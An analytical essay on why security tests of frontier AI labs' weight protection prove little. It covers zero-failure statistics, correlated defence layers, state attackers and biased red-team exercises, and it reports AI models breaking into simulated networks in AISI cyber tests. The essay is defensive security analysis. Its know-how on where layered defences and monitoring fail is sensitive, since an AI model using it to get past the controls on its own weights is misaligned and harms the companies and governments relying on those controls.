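When Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's private code repository, they proved that a way in existed that week. Cathedral's failed attempts on Anthropic's own software prove much less, because a better team, or the same AI agents given another week, might have succeeded.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that this asymmetry affects all of computer security. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because calling it secure is partly a claim about the future. This makes some security advice impossible to refute. One theft would refute the claim that a two-person rule is enough to protect the weights, but nothing could refute the claim that the rule is necessary, because a company without one may simply not have lost its weights yet. Similarly, Herley had used a six-character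 lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't refute the advice to choose a longer one.

Requirements therefore accumulate, because each new attack is a reason to add a measure but no observation is a reason to drop one. Herley also sees no systematic way to rank the measures. RAND had a similar problem when its experts agreed more about which measures belong at each security level than about which ones provide most of the protection.

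A claim about security becomes testable once it has a deadline. No test can disprove "Somebody will steal Larkfield's weights," because the theft could still happen later. A testable version is "Testers with an engineer's account will get 125 gigabytes out within twelve weeks." If the testers succeed, they have proved that a route exists for someone who already has the account, but not that an outsider could get the account.

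### Ten failures in a row

Suppose Larkfield repairs its defences and testers then fail in all ten attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)^10. This equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, so testers with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. Statisticians call 26% the upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence.

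| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Surgeons face the same problem when they report a series of operations without a death. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives them a shortcut: after more than thirty cases without a bad outcome, the upper limit on the risk is about three divided by the number of cases. Larkfield's exercise allows only three attempts a year, so it would need ten years to reach thirty, and by then its network and its attackers would have changed.

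RAND gives its lowest feasibility score to attacks with up to a 20% chance of success. It takes fourteen straight failures to bring the upper limit on an attack's success rate below 20%, so ten would not be enough to show that it belongs in that group. Even an attack with the lowest score can be likely to succeed if repeated, since ten independent attempts at 20% each would succeed at least once 89% of the time.

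A small number of attempts is an equally poor measure of success. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview took over a previously unbeaten simulated network in three of ten attempts. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. On another network it succeeded in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. If Larkfield's testers succeeded in two of three attempts one year and one of three the next, that would be even weaker evidence that its security had improved.

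What a test result proves also depends on what Larkfield knew beforehand. Suppose that companies like it are either weak, with a 30% chance that each attempt succeeds, or strong, with a 1% chance. If half of them are weak, ten failed attempts leave a 3% chance that Larkfield is weak. If nine in ten are weak, that chance is 22%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all available information in this way, instead of relying on a deliberately cautious upper limit.

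All these figures measure what the testing team could do, and they apply to a foreign intelligence service only if it is no better than that team. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) used a simulated network called Zero Energy. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, the network would have looked secure. However often that model failed, AISI could not have inferred that two newer models would beat the network in every run they completed. Results can also go out of date quickly. In Irregular's tests of complete attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

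### When layers fail together

If four of the independent layers of defence that RAND describes each failed one time in ten, all four would fail together once in 10,000 attacks. Nobody could confirm that rate by attacking the whole system. Under the statistical rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher would take about 30,000 attempts without a success. The rate has to be calculated by multiplying the estimated failure rates of the separate layers, which is valid only if the layers fail independently.

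Now suppose one administrator can switch off every layer, and an adversary has a 2% chance of bribing, threatening or deceiving that person into doing so.

| Layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared administrator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 34 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 50 |

With four layers, the administrator makes a complete failure about 200 times more likely. Adding four more layers would be expensive and barely change that risk. Larkfield would do better to divide the administrator's job among people who cannot reset one another's passwords. A shared supplier causes the same problem, because one malicious update could open every layer that runs the supplier's software.

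These layers would not count as independent by RAND's definition, but a company can easily mistake dependent layers for independent ones. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 report from the US Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a weapon system that limited what each user could do but sent passwords across its internal network unencrypted. An ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it, bypassing the limits.

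Layers can also fail together without sharing anything, because the same attacker faces all of them. Suppose one operation in five comes from a state that beats each of four layers half the time, and the rest come from criminals who never beat any. Each layer fails one time in ten on average, but all four fail together in one operation in 80 (0.2 × 0.5^4).

Testing each layer separately, as RAND requires, would not reveal these connections. Testers also need to look for any person, account, supplier or building that could defeat two layers at once.

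Multiplying cautious estimates causes the opposite error, overstating the risk. Suppose testers attack each of four layers ten times and never get through. Multiplying the four upper limits of 26% gives a 0.45% chance that all four layers fail. A more moderate estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each set of ten, which gives one in twelve per layer and about 0.005% for all four. The cautious figure is more than ninety times higher. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about this compounded pessimism. Larkfield should multiply its best estimates, say how uncertain they are, and then add the chance of a shared failure. If that chance is 2%, it is larger than either figure.

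### Can anything stop a top-priority operation?

Some of RAND's experts thought level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The best argument for level 3 is that if little software can reach the weights, even the richest attacker, with a thousand skilled hackers, has little to attack. At that level, the weights are stored in a few places, no more than twenty people can copy them, and staff normally use them through simple programs designed to make copying difficult. A zero-day that defeats one of the two layers should leave the other intact.

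The best argument on the other side is that a state can exploit something the defender never thought of. An OC5 team would have years to find a single weakness. Attackers have got into Iran's nuclear programme and several American intelligence agencies, all of which had strong reasons to keep spies out. RAND assumes that states have methods unknown even to security experts. Many of the national security specialists it consulted said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

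A proven state theft from a company at level 3 would refute the optimists. But however many years passed without a known theft, the pessimists could always reply that one had gone unnoticed or hadn't happened yet. They may still be right, but this is a good reason to ask them for a forecast with a date.

A defence that a state could eventually beat still has value if it makes the theft slower, easier to notice or more demanding of the state's resources. Both sides also overlook this, because they treat security as all or nothing. Suppose an intruder has a 5% chance of discovery in each month inside Larkfield's network. Larkfield would have a 19% chance of discovering a four-month operation before it finished, and a 71% chance for a two-year one. Resources matter because even the most capable states mount only a handful of OC5 operations. If a routine operation isn't enough to rob Larkfield,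 a state has to use one of that handful to try, and give up some other important target.

That deterrent is weakest for the companies with the most valuable models, which may be every state's first targets. For them, the better reason to invest is the chance of detecting an attack. If they detect an intruder early, they can disconnect their servers. If they detect a theft too late to stop it, they can at least warn their government that another state has the model.

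### How tests mislead in practice

Most exercises make defences look better than they are. GAO reviewed the US Defense Department's security tests of weapon systems between 2012 and 2017. Nearly every system under development had flaws that could compromise its mission, and testers often found them with simple tools. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control within a day. The tests were so limited that GAO concluded the department still did not know the full extent of the problem.

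Most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, whereas a determined adversary could spend months or years. One system relied on a contractor's corporate network, which testers were not allowed to attack. The tests GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts and generally left out industrial control systems. *Cyber Assessments*, from the Defense Department's own testing office (DOT&E), warned in 2019 that the gap between its red teams and hostile states was widening, and that unrepresentative tests could create a "false sense of confidence".

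Such limits make a failed attack less reassuring. They also make a successful one more alarming, because if testers can take over a system in 41 hours, a state with a year probably can too.

Some of the officials responsible for the weapons drew the opposite conclusion and called the tests unrealistic, because the testers had received more access and design information than an adversary would have. Test organisations and the NSA replied that this extra help compensates for the testers' deadlines and small budgets, which adversaries don't have. The reply is convincing for design documents, which a patient spy could obtain, but would be less convincing if the testers had received a password that no spy could get.

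Advance warning also makes a defence look stronger than it is, as it did at Y-12, and the relationship between tester and client can do the same. A firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to describe a theft as partial or unlikely, although a firm that also sells repairs has a reason to exaggerate. The client can then choose which results to publish. If Larkfield has an even chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has an 88% chance of passing at least one, and it could publish only that result without saying anything false.

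When the same firm runs repeated tests, the defenders learn to recognise its methods. Suppose Larkfield detected 30% of its regular testers' actions in the first year and 90% in the third, while its detection rate for an unfamiliar team rose only from 30% to 40%. Its reports would show the rise to 90%, but it would detect 40% of a foreign service's actions.

Secrecy makes all of these biases harder to correct. GAO found barriers to sharing information about flaws and threats even within the Defense Department. Outsiders comparing AI companies have still less information. EconoTimes reported that reviewers put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, but outsiders cannot examine the evidence behind that rating.

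### Getting more from a test

Retests are the most obvious improvement, but organisations often fail to act on the first test. When testers returned to one weapon system, they found that its managers had fixed only one of twenty known flaws, and the testers took control again using the same flaws. Officials said they had a solution but had not applied it because of a contractor's error. A retest would catch unfixed flaws like these, but repeating an old attack reveals little about routes that nobody has found.

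Rotating teams helps find those routes. If one team fails ten times for the same reason, such as a lack of hardware expertise, the ten failures may be little more evidence than one. But when a new team gets in, Larkfield can't tell whether its defences have weakened or the testers are better. Each new team could therefore begin by repeating a fixed set of old attacks, which would keep part of the result comparable from year to year.

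Two teams working separately can also help estimate how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with five in common. The second team has found a quarter of the flaws the first team found. If it has found the same share of all flaws, there are about 60 in total, and 30 remain undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

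Tests that the defenders don't know about show how they behave on an ordinary day. In one of the tests GAO reviewed, the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but its warning was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention. In another, testers crashed a system by restarting it, and the operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Larkfield could measure how much advance notice matters by running similar attacks with and without it. If it caught 90% with notice and 40% without, it would know that its tools work but its daily routine lets most attacks through.

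Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". The result therefore revealed a mistake about attackers' abilities as well as weaknesses in a network. With little effort, Larkfield could ask its security chief and its testers to write down the probability that each stage of an attack will succeed. One common score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If the security chief gave a theft a 5% chance, the testers gave it 60%, and it succeeded, the security chief would score about 0.90 and the testers 0.16. A single forecast could be unlucky, but twenty would begin to show whose judgement Larkfield should trust about attacks that it can't test.

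Confidential sharing would add the most evidence and is the hardest to arrange. If six developers each recorded ten failed attempts, the upper limit on the average success rate across all sixty would be about 5%, though one company could still be far more vulnerable than the others. The companies would have to agree on the testers' budget, time and starting access, and on what counts as a theft. A neutral body could collect this information along with the forecasts and outcomes. It should not collect the attack routes, because a spy who stole them could use them to break into all six companies.
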